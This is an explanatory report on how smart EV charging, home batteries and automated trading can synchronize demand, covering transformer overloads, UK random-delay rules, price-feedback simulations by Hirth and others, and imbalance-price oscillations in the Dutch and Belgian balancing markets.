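Batteries that charge from the grid at night can create a similar peak. *The impact of residential solar and battery storage on energy demand and the grid* (Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2026) covers 708 installations in low-income British households. The study used a randomized encouragement design, in which people are chosen at random to receive an offer or a prompt to take part. According to what appears to be the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments, estimates made without random assignment are only as reliable as the comparison group.

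The households' tariff was cheapest from 02:00 to 05:00 and most expensive from 16:00 to 19:00. According to *The overlooked price feedback*, the average household's imports from the grid peaked at 02:00, about 40% above its evening peak before the installation. This comparison concerns the household's own demand, so it needs no simulated street.

The effect on a transformer depends on how many of the homes it serves have a battery. If homes without a battery draw 30% of their evening peak at 02:00, in line with the figures above, the street's night load would pass its old evening peak only when almost two thirds of the homes had one. The threshold for cars is much lower because one car charger draws several times as much power as an ordinary home. But an average over many homes and nights can understate a street's worst night, so a real transformer might reach its old peak sooner.

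### Paying aggregators to spread demand

Samende and colleagues propose that the network operator pay aggregators for spreading their customers' demand. The operator would periodically allocate each aggregator a capacity, based on the aggregator's past demand and the current state of the network. The scheme divides the aggregator's total demand into four bands:

| Band | Share of allocated capacity |
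|---|---|
| Low demand | 0–40% |
| Ideal demand | 40–70% |
| High demand | 70–100% |
| Critical overload | above 100% |

An aggregator earns most by staying in the ideal band. The operator pays it a flat payment for every kWh of demand below the allocated capacity. If the aggregator exceeds that capacity in a settlement period, the operator may withhold part of the payment, but can waive this deduction when the network is not congested. The aggregator also earns a diversification reward, which grows as it improves its "diversification factor", a measure of how evenly it has spread demand over time.

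In the ten-home example, suppose the operator allocates the full 24 kW of headroom to one aggregator. The ideal band then runs from 9.6 to 16.8 kW. Two cars charging at once draw 14 kW, which is inside the band, and three draw 21 kW, which is above it. But the ten cars together need 140 kWh in eight hours, an average of 17.5 kW, so the aggregator can't stay in the ideal band all night and finish charging every car on time. It would have to use the high-demand band for some hours, which is safe for the transformer but earns less, or leave a car partly charged.

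The payment gives the aggregator a financial reason to consider the load on the transformer, which the retail tariff did not. But an aggregator can still choose to exceed its capacity if it gains more from cheap electricity than it loses through the network operator's deduction, whereas a power limit set by the operator would not allow this. The diversification reward also depends on how the operator measures improvement. If the operator compares an aggregator with its own past, one whose cars used to charge all at once has more to gain than one that always spread out their charging. Samende and colleagues give no formula for the factor and leave real-time operation of the scheme to future work. Their trial shows the problem in detail but does not show how well the payment would solve it.

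### Two per cent of the country's chargers

Simultaneous charging can also upset the national balance of supply and demand, the main concern of the report by Sygensys. Sygensys collected possible failures in brainstorming sessions with specialists from the system operator, a network operator and research bodies. The report is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for judging how likely each failure is. Sygensys develops technology for stabilizing grids, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

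Its central calculation starts from forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in Britain in 2035. If 2% of their chargers, at 7 kW each, switch on at the same moment, demand rises by

$$12\ \text{million} \times 0.02 \times 7\ \text{kW} = 1.7\ \text{GW}$$

at the low end and by 3.6 GW at the high end. For comparison, each of the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C will supply 1.6 GW. Sygensys considers a jump in demand of this size significantly more severe than the loss of supply in August 2019, when over a million British customers lost power. The 2% correspond to 240,000 to 520,000 cars, few enough that one popular tariff or one large aggregator could control them all.

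Sygensys distinguishes three kinds of disturbance by how fast demand changes and whether it changes back. A step happens within about ten seconds. A ramp takes longer, typically up to a few minutes. In an oscillation, a group of chargers switches on and off repeatedly.

Sudden steps in demand are the most direct result of time-of-use tariffs. The internet keeps the clocks in smart chargers accurate to within a second, whereas clocks that people set by hand can be several minutes apart. Better clocks therefore remove accidental variation in when charging starts, much as more reliable scheduling agents do. Sygensys shows a recording of the British grid's frequency on the night of 2 December 2021, with disturbances at midnight and at 00:30, which was then the start of Octopus Go's cheap rate. Sygensys warns that this timing does not prove that car chargers were the cause. The system operator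 could still manage the disturbances easily enough.

Ramps give power stations and batteries time to respond, but they must be able to keep up. The system operator already has trouble keeping up with interconnectors, the cables that carry power to and from other countries. In one event, three interconnectors changed their flow together by about 2,050 megawatts (MW), at up to 275 MW per minute, and the frequency moved just outside its operational limits. Chargers can also cause a ramp without a price signal. If an aggregator's computers fail, chargers may start immediately instead of waiting. A storm warning could prompt thousands of owners to press "charge now".

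Oscillations can begin when several controllers compete for one device. Some early owners of smart chargers saw their charger switch on and off repeatedly, as the aggregator turned it on and the home's own energy manager turned it off to avoid overloading the supply. Sygensys is concerned that the same kind of conflict across many homes could cause swings of a gigawatt or more, but it reports no case of such swings.

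A brief fault on the high-voltage grid can also affect many chargers at once. In a single test of one home installation, Sygensys found that an interruption of a tenth of a second stopped the charging until someone reset the equipment by hand, so a fault could switch off many such chargers together. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, recommends chargers that draw less power when the voltage falls. Its *Electric Vehicle Dynamic Charging Performance Characteristics during Bulk Power System Disturbances* describes simulations in which some charger models helped the grid recover from a fault and others made recovery harder. Changing the charging schedule would not solve this problem.

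### What British law requires of a charger

The UK government made *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* in December 2021, and they came into force on 30 June 2022. According to UK government guidance for sellers, they apply to charge points sold in Great Britain for private use at home or at work. Two of their requirements deal with the timing of charging.

Every charger must come with default charging hours outside peak hours, which the law defines as 08:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00 on weekdays. The owner can accept, change or remove these hours on first use and at any time afterwards, and can override them for a single charge. A charger sold with a demand-response agreement is exempt if its settings comply with that agreement.

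A home charger must wait for a random time, chosen to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its charging power. The maximum delay is 600 seconds by default, but it must be possible to change this remotely, up to at least 1,800 seconds. The owner can cancel any individual delay. The charger does not have to wait if it has already had an equivalent delay or is providing what the law calls "response services" to the grid.

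The government chose ten minutes partly to avoid annoying drivers. Its impact assessment, which Sygensys quotes, mentions concerns about consumers' experience and describes the delay as only a partial answer to sudden spikes. Sygensys objects that the figure was not based on the grid's needs alone. It also points out that the delay does not cover timers in cars, and that a charger can't prevent a car from stopping its own charging. Because the law ends peak hours at 11:00 and 22:00, Sygensys expects demand to jump at those times. Manufacturers could avoid some of this by choosing different default hours, since the law does not require charging to begin at 22:00.

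According to the impact assessment, the government already planned a second phase of regulation before 2025 and expected to hold an early review to fit it. Both PAS 1878, a specification for smart appliances in general, and the specification for British smart meters already included a similar random delay. For smart appliances, the government had set out four principles: grid stability, cyber security, data privacy and the ability to work with any company's demand-response service.

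### How a random delay turns a step into a ramp

Suppose that $N$ chargers, each with power $P$, receive the same signal to start, and each waits for a random time between zero and $D$. If every delay is equally likely, half the chargers have started by the middle of the period and all of them by the end. Demand therefore rises steadily at a rate of

$$\text{ramp rate} = \frac{N P}{D}$$

If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each start at the same time, demand jumps by 700 MW. The default random delay spreads this increase out to 70 MW per minute. The table gives the rates for larger groups.

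| Combined power of the chargers | Ramp with delays up to 10 minutes | Ramp with delays up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 GW | 70 MW per minute | 23 MW per minute |
| 1.7 GW | 170 MW per minute | 56 MW per minute |
| 3.6 GW | 360 MW per minute | 120 MW per minute |
| 20 GW | 2,000 MW per minute | 670 MW per minute |

The random-delay rule works very well against a sudden jump in demand. When chargers start at random times over ten minutes, only one in sixty starts in any ten seconds, so the most severe version of the 2% case adds about 60 MW in that time instead of 3.6 GW. With hundreds of thousands of chargers, chance variation barely affects the steady rise in demand.

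Even with the random delay, demand can rise too fast. In the most severe 2% case, it rises faster than the 275 MW per minute at which the three interconnectors pushed the frequency out of its operational range. The last row of the table uses a forecast that cars in the 2030s could draw 20 GW at the busiest time if nobody managed their charging. If all those cars waited for the same cheap rate, demand would rise by 2 GW per minute for ten minutes, which Sygensys calls far beyond what the operator can currently manage. Keeping the rise to 275 MW per minute would require delays of up to about 73 minutes, more than twice the longest delay that the law requires chargers to support. This case is extreme because it assumes that everyone has the same tariff hours. Suppliers could achieve much the same effect as longer delays by starting their cheap rates at different times.

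### Why the delay cannot protect ten homes

A short random delay helps the national grid because demand rises more slowly, which gives generators time to respond. It does not reduce the peak load on a transformer, because just as many cars end up charging at once.

In the ten-home example, the default delay makes the chargers start at random moments between 22:00 and 22:10. All ten are on by 22:10, and none finishes its two hours of charging before midnight. The 30 kW transformer therefore carries 76 kW for at least 110 minutes, instead of 120 minutes without the delay. With delays of up to 30 minutes, it still carries 76 kW for at least 90 minutes. Whenever the longest delay $D$ is shorter than the charging time $T$, all the cars charge together for at least $T - D$. The rule would lower this peak only if the cars needed a few minutes of charging.

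A much longer delay would help but not solve the problem. The longest delay that still lets every car finish by 06:00 is six hours. Between midnight and 04:00, the cars would then draw 23.3 kW on average, just within the 24 kW of headroom, but at any given moment there would be about a 44% chance that four or more were charging, which is enough to exceed it.

With random start times, an overload at some point in the night is practically certain. To keep to three cars at a time, the fourth car must start at least two hours after the first, the seventh at least two hours after the fourth, and the tenth at least two hours after the seventh. The tenth must therefore start at least six hours after the first. The longest possible delay is six hours, so this works only if the first car starts at exactly 22:00, the fourth at midnight, the seventh at 02:00 and the tenth at 04:00.

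Random starts work better on larger networks, because chance variation matters less in a big group. *The overlooked price feedback* lists several simulations that compare ways of starting. Jones and colleagues (2022) studied ten American feeders and found that starting immediately raised the residential feeder peak by 20%, whereas random starts lowered it by 5%. Hein and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural German transformer at 30% adoption of electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. Price-optimized schedules loaded it to 253% of its rating. Random starts reduced the load to 112%, which still exceeded the transformer's rating.

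Fixed differences in start times can do more than random delays. Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated an Australian feeder where every household had an electric car and a tariff with the same off-peak start. Of the 56 transformers, 34 were overloaded, and staggering the start times avoided the overloads. To copy this on a small transformer, a supplier would have to know which of its customers share one, and other suppliers' customers on the same street would have to fit into the same sequence.

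## Whether rebound peaks survive when prices respond: simulations of German homes

The simulations that found overloaded transformers in Germany and Australia fixed the electricity price before any car started to charge. Under that assumption, the cheapest hour stays cheapest however many cars charge in it, so every agent picks it. A fixed price is realistic for a single car, but several million cars use enough power to raise the wholesale price in the hours when they charge. Some owners would then save money by charging at another time. This price feedback could spread charging out without central coordination.

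In *Smart charging without rebound peaks* and two companion papers from autumn 2026, Lion Hirth, an energy economist at the Hertie School in Berlin, argues that most published simulations exaggerate rebound peaks because they leave out how prices respond to demand. Of the 38 simulations of price-responsive car charging in the review, 34 fixed prices in advance. *The overlooked price feedback* covers 18 simulations of home batteries, none of which let prices respond. The argument is strong for a country where real-time prices and flexible devices are common everywhere, but much weaker for streets that adopt them early, and it hardly applies to time-of-use tariffs.

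### How charging changes the price

Wind and solar farms cost almost nothing to run, so the wholesale price depends mainly on how much demand they leave for other power stations. This remainder is the residual load. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* calculates it for each hour $t$ as

$$R_t = L_t - W_t - S_t + F_t - E_t$$

where $L_t$ is national demand, $W_t$ is wind power and $S_t$ is solar power. $F_t$ accounts for exports and pumped storage, averaged over the day. $E_t$ is the power that batteries and cars supply minus the power they draw, so charging makes it negative and raises the residual load. The price follows from

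$$p_t = a R_t^3 + \varepsilon_t$$

In German data for 2025, $a$ is about 0.0018 when the price is in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the residual load is in gigawatts (GW). The cubic curve reflects the order in which power stations run, from cheapest to most expensive. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the actual price that the curve misses, and charging does not affect it.

In an equilibrium, prices result from national demand, including the charging, and no owner can cut their bill by shifting charging to another hour at those prices.

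Suppose two million cars each need 7 kWh, have a 7 kW charger and can charge only between 03:00 and 05:00. Before they charge, the residual load is 20 GW in the first hour and 24 GW in the second. With $\varepsilon_t$ set to zero, the price curve gives the following:

| | 03:00–04:00 | 04:00–05:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any charging | 20 GW, €14 | 24 GW, €25 |
| All cars charge in the first hour | 34 GW, €71 | 24 GW, €25 |
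| Equilibrium | 29 GW, €44 | 29 GW, €44 |

A simulation with fixed prices puts all 14 GW of car charging into the first hour and still prices it at €14 per MWh. In reality, that demand would raise the price to €71, and the owners would have paid less by waiting. In equilibrium, the cars draw 9 GW in the first hour and 5 GW in the second. The price is then €44 in both hours, so no owner can save money by switching.

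On a street with ten such cars, the charging peak falls from 70 kW to 45 kW if each car follows the national split. Everything else adds 6 kW, so the transformer carries 51 kW, still far above the 30 kW rating in the ten-home example. The feedback lowers the peak, but possibly not enough, because the wholesale price contains no information about the transformer.

Real-time prices usually come from an auction held the day before, so the price is already final when the cars plug in. Charging can therefore affect the price only if bidders expect it. A retailer that overlooks its customers' cars buys too little electricity for the cheap hours and pays for the shortfall at the imbalance price, the charge for differences between what a company bought and what its customers used. *The overlooked price feedback* argues that this gives retailers a reason to bid for more power in cheap hours. If they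 don't, trading firms can notice the pattern and profit by buying power for those hours in advance, which raises the price just as the retailers' bids would. This feedback is more direct when the retailer itself controls the battery, because it sees the effect of its own purchases.

### One street copied 190,000 times

*Smart charging without rebound peaks* simulates 100 single-family homes behind one transformer for every hour of a year, using German weather, demand and prices from 2025. Half the homes have solar panels. One in five has a heat pump, and one in five has an electric car that charges regardless of price. Hirth then adds cars whose charging is scheduled to minimize their owners' bills, in up to half the homes. Each has an 11 kW charger and a 60 kWh battery, which must be at least 80% full whenever the car leaves.

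Power from these cars can also supply the house or be sold to the grid, so they store electricity for trading as well as for driving. To connect the street to the national price, the model assumes 190,000 identical streets, with a total of 9.5 million optimized cars and 105 GW of charging power.

The main results compare the average load in the busiest 1% of hours with that of the same street without optimized cars. They are adjusted for growth in electricity use, so a peak that grows as fast as annual consumption counts as no change.

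| Case, with optimized cars in half the homes | Peak with fixed prices | Peak with price feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars charge but never supply power | +119% | −6% |
| 22 kW chargers instead of 11 kW | +549% | +8% |
| Measured household demand from Zurich | +344% | +41% |
| Power system planned for 2035 | +264% | +43% |
| Only half as many streets have such cars | +260% | +42% |
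| Only a quarter as many streets have such cars | +260% | +78% |

With fixed prices, the peak exceeds its old level once 5% to 10% of homes have an optimized car. When prices respond to charging, it does so only at about 35%. Charging spreads out partly because the fleet raises the price in the cheapest hours until several hours cost the same. The smaller price differences also make trading less profitable, so the cars' schedules depend more on when their owners drive and how much solar power each home produces, which differ from house to house.

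Home batteries show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *The overlooked price feedback*, half the homes have an 8 kWh, 4 kW battery. The peak rises by 83% with fixed prices but falls by 6% with price feedback. All the batteries charge or discharge together at full power in 169 hours of the year with fixed prices, compared with 7 hours with price feedback. The average correlation between two batteries' schedules drops from 0.88 to 0.54, so the transformer needs a smaller margin under Boiteux and Stasi's rule.

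The 5% for cars is adjusted for their added consumption, but a transformer has to carry that consumption too. Optimized cars raise the street's annual electricity use by 18%. Without the adjustment, the peak grows by about a quarter, from 143 kW to roughly 177 kW. The unadjusted peak under fixed prices is about 600 kW, so the feedback still prevents most of the increase, but a transformer that was nearly full before would need replacing with or without it. Trading also inflates the figure for fixed prices. For cars that only charge, the feedback removes an increase of 119%, less than half as much.

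Earlier models with price feedback show more clearly that the peak shrinks than that it disappears. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* discusses four of them. Lilienkamp and colleagues modelled 16,191 representative German networks inside a European electricity market and found that holding prices fixed made the national charging peak 75% higher. Even with responsive prices, charging added up to 40 GW in single hours, and up to 7.8 GW of it had to move to other times to respect transformer limits. Verzijlbergh and colleagues simulated 500 cars on a Dutch cable with 1,000 homes. With 15 GW of wind power in the country, charging when power was cheap raised the cable's peak by 47%, compared with 35% for charging without regard to price. With 2 GW of wind, there was no new peak.

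### Why the price curve drops out

The third paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new…* (Hirth, 2026), replaces the simulation with a few lines of algebra. With fixed prices, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour. The new peak is the other load in that hour plus the combined power of the batteries. In the German case, 78 kW of other load plus 50 batteries at 4 kW each gives 278 kW, compared with an old evening peak of 169 kW.

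With the feedback, the national fleet fills the dip in residual load during the night, much as water fills a valley. Suppose the residual load falls at a steady rate $r$ to its lowest point and then rises at the same rate, so that the dip has the shape of a V. If the fleet fills it to a depth $D$, charging lasts for $2D/r$ hours, and its power climbs steadily to $D$ and then falls back to zero. The energy $E$ that the fleet charges is therefore half of $D$ times $2D/r$:

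$$\frac{D^2}{r} = E \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \sqrt{rE}$$

A street that holds a share $s$ of the national fleet contributes the same share of the charging. Its highest charging power is therefore

$$s\sqrt{rE}$$

On the critical winter night in the German data, the residual load changes by 3.9 GW per hour and the batteries absorb 76 GWh, so they fill the dip in residual load to a depth of about 17 GW. Divided equally among 190,000 streets, this is 91 kW of charging per street. Other load at that hour is 68 kW, so the total is 159 kW, just below the old peak. The simulation gives 163 kW.

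The price curve doesn't appear in the formula. In equilibrium the price is the same in all charging hours, and any curve that rises with residual load can give equal prices only if the residual load is equal too. The two-hour example would therefore end in 9 GW and 5 GW with a steeper or flatter curve as well. The power of each charger also drops out, provided it is high enough, which is why 22 kW chargers make so little difference in the table. (*Smart charging without rebound peaks* still names high charging power in its conclusion as a cause of larger peaks, which its own result of +8% hardly supports.)

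The peak is higher when the price dip is sharper. A short burst of wind in the middle of the night makes power cheap for only a few hours, and the whole fleet has to charge in that time. This is why more wind power raises the peak in the simulations.

The close match between formula and simulation confirms the reasoning, but it is not independent evidence about real grids. Both use the same assumptions and data, and Hirth had to take the critical night from the simulation. The formula predicts the simulated peaks poorly when applied to each winter night.

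### Streets that are ahead of the country

National prices respond to national demand, so if a street has many optimized cars but the country has few, the street's charging cannot move prices and the result for fixed prices applies. The formula covers less extreme cases. If half as many streets have batteries, each of those streets holds twice the share of a fleet half as large, so its charging peak rises by a factor of $2/\sqrt{2}$, or 41%. The battery simulation gives a rise of 42%.

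Early adoption is almost certain to be uneven. Few households in the European Union have real-time price contracts yet, so a street where half the homes follow such prices is far ahead of the rest of its country. In the car simulation with fixed prices, a new peak appears once one home in ten has a car with optimized charging. Over the next few years, the most vulnerable transformers may therefore be those in wealthy suburbs, and price feedback would begin to protect them only after the rest of the country had caught up. Network operators cannot wait until then, because new transformers take a long time to be delivered.

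Small transformers have a further problem because some will, by chance, serve an unusually high share of homes with optimized cars. If half of all homes own an optimized car and ownership is random, about one in six groups of ten homes will have seven or more of these owners. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* tests groups of 25 to 400 homes and finds only small differences, but it does not test groups as small as those that many North American transformers serve.

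Local clouds can also make a street draw more power from the grid when national prices are low. On a day when most of Germany is sunny, power is cheap around noon and batteries charge everywhere. Hirth estimates that the batteries on a street in the main battery case would then charge at about 145 kW. Normally the neighbourhood's own solar panels supply much of this power. If a cloud covers them, the street has to draw it through the transformer, which has room for only about 110 kW before the load exceeds the old peak. How often this happens is unknown, because the simulation uses weather data that average out local clouds.

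### When devices flip between hours

The two-hour example shows a weakness in the equilibrium. Because the price is €44 in both hours, an owner has no reason to prefer either one. But the equilibrium holds only if the cars together draw 9 GW in the first hour and 5 GW in the second, and the price does not lead them to that split.

Suppose every agent picks the first of two equally cheap hours. All 14 GW of charging starts at 03:00, and retailers who had bought power for 9 GW are 5 GW short. The next night they buy everything for 03:00, which raises the auction price for that hour to €71 and leaves 04:00 at €25, so all the cars wait until 04:00. On the third night the retailers buy for 04:00, which raises that hour's price to €99, and the cars go back to 03:00. Every night the retailers misjudge demand and charging on the street with ten cars peaks at 70 kW.

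*The overlooked price feedback* describes this flipping for identical batteries that face a posted price, which stays fixed when their owners respond to it. The simulations avoid the problem by calculating the equilibrium directly and assuming that households carry it out. For the cars, a single optimization schedules every home and large storage plant in the country together. Hirth shows that the resulting schedule is also optimal for each owner at the resulting prices, but separate agents who know only the prices might not find it.

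Differences between homes make flipping less likely. Drivers leave at different times, and batteries differ in size and in how much wear their owners will accept. With enough variety, each device has one best schedule and the retailers can predict the total. Retailers that control the batteries can carry out the schedule they bought. The worst case is a large number of similar devices running the same software. How a popular app chooses between equally cheap hours would then affect the transformer's load more than the price would, and the feedback makes such ties common.

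Another remedy would be to update the price after each decision. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* cites Flath and Gottwalt's simulation of 900 homes with their own wind power. When the homes faced a posted price, their peak demand for outside power was about 11 times as high as under a flat tariff. A price that changed after each car chose its schedule removed the new peak. But that price depended on the load of the same 900 homes, whereas a national price reflects conditions on one street only indirectly.

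### Why time-of-use tariffs do not benefit

A time-of-use tariff sets its cheap hours months or years in advance. The price at 22:00 stays the same until the retailer revises the tariff, no matter how many cars start charging at that hour. Hirth therefore applies the formula for fixed prices to such tariffs. He also reports a simulation that took the hours and prices from the equilibrium, and the peak was the same as with fixed prices.

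Network charges that vary by time of day have the same effect. If a household pays a wholesale price that responds to demand plus a network charge that drops at midnight, a large enough drop can determine when the car charges. The rebound peaks in Alberta and Britain occurred under rewards or tariffs with fixed hours, so they do not contradict Hirth's results, which weaken the case for restricting real-time prices to protect local grids.

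### What grid planners know in advance

Expectations matter for power stations as well as for retailers. Many plants need hours to start, so planners have to decide the day before which ones will run. Lavin and Hale (2026), in *How Improved Forecasting Can Increase the Bulk Power System Value of Price-Responsive…*, simulated this decision at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, for a hypothetical New England grid in 2038 where 45% of cars and other light vehicles are electric. The cars followed either real-time prices or a time-of-use tariff, and the prices did not respond to their charging. They varied whether the planners foresaw the charging.

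When 14% of all light vehicles used real-time prices to schedule their charging over a whole week, running the power system cost $96 more per participating vehicle per year if planners had expected ordinary charging, and $62 less if they had forecast the response perfectly. The laboratory's 2022 study had assumed the worst case, in which planners don't forecast the response, and concluded that price-following cars raise costs when more than a small share of drivers takes part. Lavin and Hale now consider that too pessimistic, especially for time-of-use tariffs, because planners can observe the response to a tariff that stays in place for years.

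The peaks remain even with a perfect forecast. With 27% of vehicles following real-time prices over a week, the steepest hourly rise in demand was 240% larger than with unmanaged charging. The simulated grid could handle this by ramping its gas plants and pumped storage up and down. When 45% of vehicles followed real-time prices, even perfect foresight did not save money.

Lavin and Hale's other improvement was to flatten each car's response by adding a small penalty to the agent's objective, one dollar for each megawatt by which charging power changes from one hour to the next. A car that can choose among four equally cheap hours then charges at a quarter of the power in each, instead of at full power in the first. With this change, time-of-use tariffs lowered the steepest rise in demand in all but one scenario. When cars scheduled each charging session separately, the tariffs also saved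 nearly as much as central control. With all the electric cars taking part, they saved $20 per car per year, compared with $23 under central control.

In the ten-home example, flattening cuts the transformer's peak load from 76 kW to 23.5 kW, because each car draws only 1.75 kW when it spreads its 14 kWh evenly over the eight cheap hours. The owners pay the same, and no agent needs information about the others. But no car finishes charging before 06:00, so an owner who leaves earlier gets less charge than with an immediate start.

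The penalty has much less effect under real-time prices, because even a small price difference between two hours outweighs it. Lavin and Hale modelled power stations and high-voltage lines but no local wires, so their results cannot show how either tariff would affect a neighbourhood transformer.

### What meters show

Measurements from homes and charging stations cannot yet settle the dispute because they mainly show what happens while price feedback is weak. The feedback needs many flexible devices across a whole market, and few countries have them yet. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* also mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet anticipate how their customers' cars respond to prices.

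Becker and colleagues used smart-meter data from 42,089 Flemish homes, 1,924 of them with electric cars, to construct groups of 10 to 250 connections. The groups with high-power car charging had their winter peak between 22:00 and 01:00, which the researchers attribute to the cheaper night tariff. The model predicts this for fixed periods. Hirth reports that Ovaere and Vergouwen found that real-time prices raise the peaks of individual households but have limited effects on the grid.

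A Danish study by Brylle and colleagues is less favourable to real-time prices. It used one week of data from a residential substation with many electric cars, and longer records from industrial sites. Of the overloads, 76% occurred at night, when prices were low and other demand was light. Load exceeded a transformer's rating by up to 50%. But Danish customers pay a network charge that varies by fixed time periods on top of the wholesale price. Both are low at night, so it is unclear from the data which of them caused the overloads.

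Two Dutch field experiments suggest that the design of the network charge matters a great deal. Van Montfoort and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 600 households with chargers, in which some paid extra for power above 5 kW. When the charge applied only from 17:00 to 02:00, drivers moved their charging to after 02:00 without reducing its power. For groups of ten homes, this shift caused more overloading than it prevented in the evening. A charge that applied at all hours did not cause this shift, but it did not reduce overloading for the groups either.

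In Utrecht, Brinkel and colleagues tested public charging stations that followed day-ahead prices and also paid a network charge based on how heavily loaded the local transformer was. Transformers were congested 1.3% of the time, down from 1.6%. The experiment also capped charging in the cheapest periods to prevent a delayed peak. It shows that real-time prices can be compatible with a safe local grid, but the operators had information about the transformer that wholesale prices do not include.

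About three in ten Finnish households have a contract that follows the hourly wholesale price. In *Sähkömarkkinan hintavolatiliteetin vaikutukset sähkön kulutusjoustoon ja sähkönjakelujärjestelmään*, a study of how volatile prices affect demand and local grids, Haakana, Haapaniemi and colleagues (2024) analysed metered consumption with a statistical model. When the price rose from zero to €100 per MWh, the average customer on an hourly-price contract used about 0.1 kW less. Each optimized car in the German simulation can change its demand by 11 kW, so most Finnish customers evidently do not yet behave like the simulated owners. When Haakana and colleagues applied the metered loads to models of rural networks, synchronized responses sometimes raised the peak, but the effects were moderate. They expect car charging to add to the load as more of it follows prices.

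The same households faced an extreme price on 24 November 2023. Bids for that day mistakenly offered the market an average of almost 5,800 MWh per hour that nobody was going to produce. The price fell to its floor of −€500 per MWh for ten hours, and households on hourly contracts could earn up to 40 cents for each kWh they used. National consumption rose about 1,000 MW above that of a normal Friday. The price had been fixed the day before, so the extra demand could not raise it. Customers responded sensibly to a price that signalled a large surplus, but much of that surplus did not exist.

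## Batteries and trading software in the Dutch and Belgian balancing markets

Companies pay or receive the imbalance price when they depart from their schedules. Unlike Finland's day-ahead price, which was final before any household responded to it, the imbalance price forms during the quarter-hour it covers, so agents that react to it change it within minutes. Fast batteries can respond to the price and relieve a shortage before it becomes expensive, but if too many react to the same data, they turn the shortage into a surplus. Dutch grid operators have recorded swings of a gigawatt that they blame on such reactions.

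### What the imbalance price is and who pays it

Every customer and power plant belongs to the portfolio of a balance responsible party, which for a household is often the retailer. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2195 of 23 November 2017* defines this party as a market participant responsible for its own imbalances. The party files a schedule with the system operator the day before. After each quarter-hour, the operator compares the schedule with metered energy and settles the difference at the imbalance price.

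The imbalance price depends on the reserves the grid operator had to use. In a shortage, the operator calls on companies that have offered to produce more or consume less, and in a surplus it does the opposite. Suppose electricity cost €80 per MWh in the day-ahead auction and a shortage pushes the imbalance price to €300. A retailer whose customers use 1 MWh more than scheduled pays €300 for it, and a battery owner who supplies 1 MWh more than scheduled receives €300. In a large surplus the price can fall below zero, and then batteries earn money by charging and solar farms by switching off.

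Companies therefore have a reason to help balance the grid without a request from the operator, a practice the industry calls passive balancing. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) describes how it began in Belgium. Before 2012, the Belgian system operator, Elia, charged companies for deviations in either direction and paid little for helpful ones. During large imbalances, companies that had been helping often returned to their own schedules, which made the imbalance worse. In 2012, Elia introduced a single price for everyone and published the state of the system in real time. Small gas-fired plants at greenhouses soon began responding to the data, providing up to 200 MW of support. Large companies joined in 2013, after Elia changed a contract that had made them fear liability for accidents on the grid.

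The published data matter most to small companies that cannot forecast the imbalance themselves. European rules require grid operators to publish the current balance within 30 minutes, but a company trading with a battery needs to know within a few minutes whether the grid is short of power. Passive balancing can lower network charges for all customers if it reduces the grid operator's costs, but households without a battery may also have to pay if it raises those costs.

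### A 200 MW shortage and a late signal

Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid 200 MW short. Several companies run batteries with the same rule. Every minute, each company raises its output by 2% of the latest published shortage, or lowers it by 2% of a published surplus. The data are $d$ minutes old. With $n$ companies, the shortage $S$ develops as

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - k\,S_{t-d}, \qquad k = 0.02\,n$$

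A negative $S$ is a surplus. The table shows how far the companies overshoot.

| Companies | Data 2 minutes old | Data 5 minutes old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No surplus | Surplus of 15 MW, then settles |
| 15 | Surplus of 52 MW, then settles | Surplus of 232 MW, then shortage of 250 MW, still growing |
| 35 | Surplus of 262 MW, then shortage of 312 MW, still growing | Surplus of 682 MW, then shortage of 1,978 MW, still growing |

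With 15 companies and a two-minute delay, the shortage is down to 20 MW after five minutes. But the latest published figure is still 140 MW, so the companies add another 42 MW and create a surplus. They then need several minutes to find out about the surplus and reduce their output.

The swings die out only if

$$k < 2\cos\!\left(\frac{d\,\pi}{2d+1}\right)$$

which allows up to 30 companies at a two-minute delay and 14 at five minutes. With no delay, it would allow 99.

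Real batteries have a maximum output, so their swings cannot grow forever. The example also leaves out the operator's own reserves, which respond to the same shortage and can add to the overshoot. Still, it shows that withholding data for longer helps only if it leads enough companies to stop reacting, because older data make each reaction more harmful. If 15 companies react to data that are two minutes old and the delay rises to five minutes, eight of them would have to stop to keep the surplus near its former size.

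### What happened in the Netherlands

Every minute, the Dutch system operator, TenneT, publishes the reserves it is using and the prices of the highest and lowest active bids. TenneT had sped up this publication by March 2022, according to the version history of its description of imbalance pricing, *Onbalansprijssystematiek* (2022).

Swings within a quarter-hour affect payments because Dutch rules then set two prices instead of one. TenneT's *Balance delta* data page calls this "regulation state 2". It generally applies when TenneT uses reserves in both directions and the net amount rises and falls within the quarter-hour. Suppose the upward price is €300 per MWh and the downward price is −€50. Companies with a shortage pay €300 per MWh, and companies with a surplus pay €50 for each extra MWh they supplied. A battery that discharged to relieve a shortage at 10:02 can therefore lose money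 if so many others did the same that TenneT had to correct a surplus at 10:10.

In March 2025 Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, sent the energy regulator evidence that such swings were increasing. On one morning the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 08:00 and 10:00, while four large connections switched rapidly on and off. The association thought the weather was an unlikely cause because the four switched at the same time. The average gap between the minute-by-minute imbalance and the quarter-hour figure rose from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Regulation state 2 also became more common, reaching 75% on extreme days. The swings affected the frequency of the whole European grid, and other countries' operators complained.

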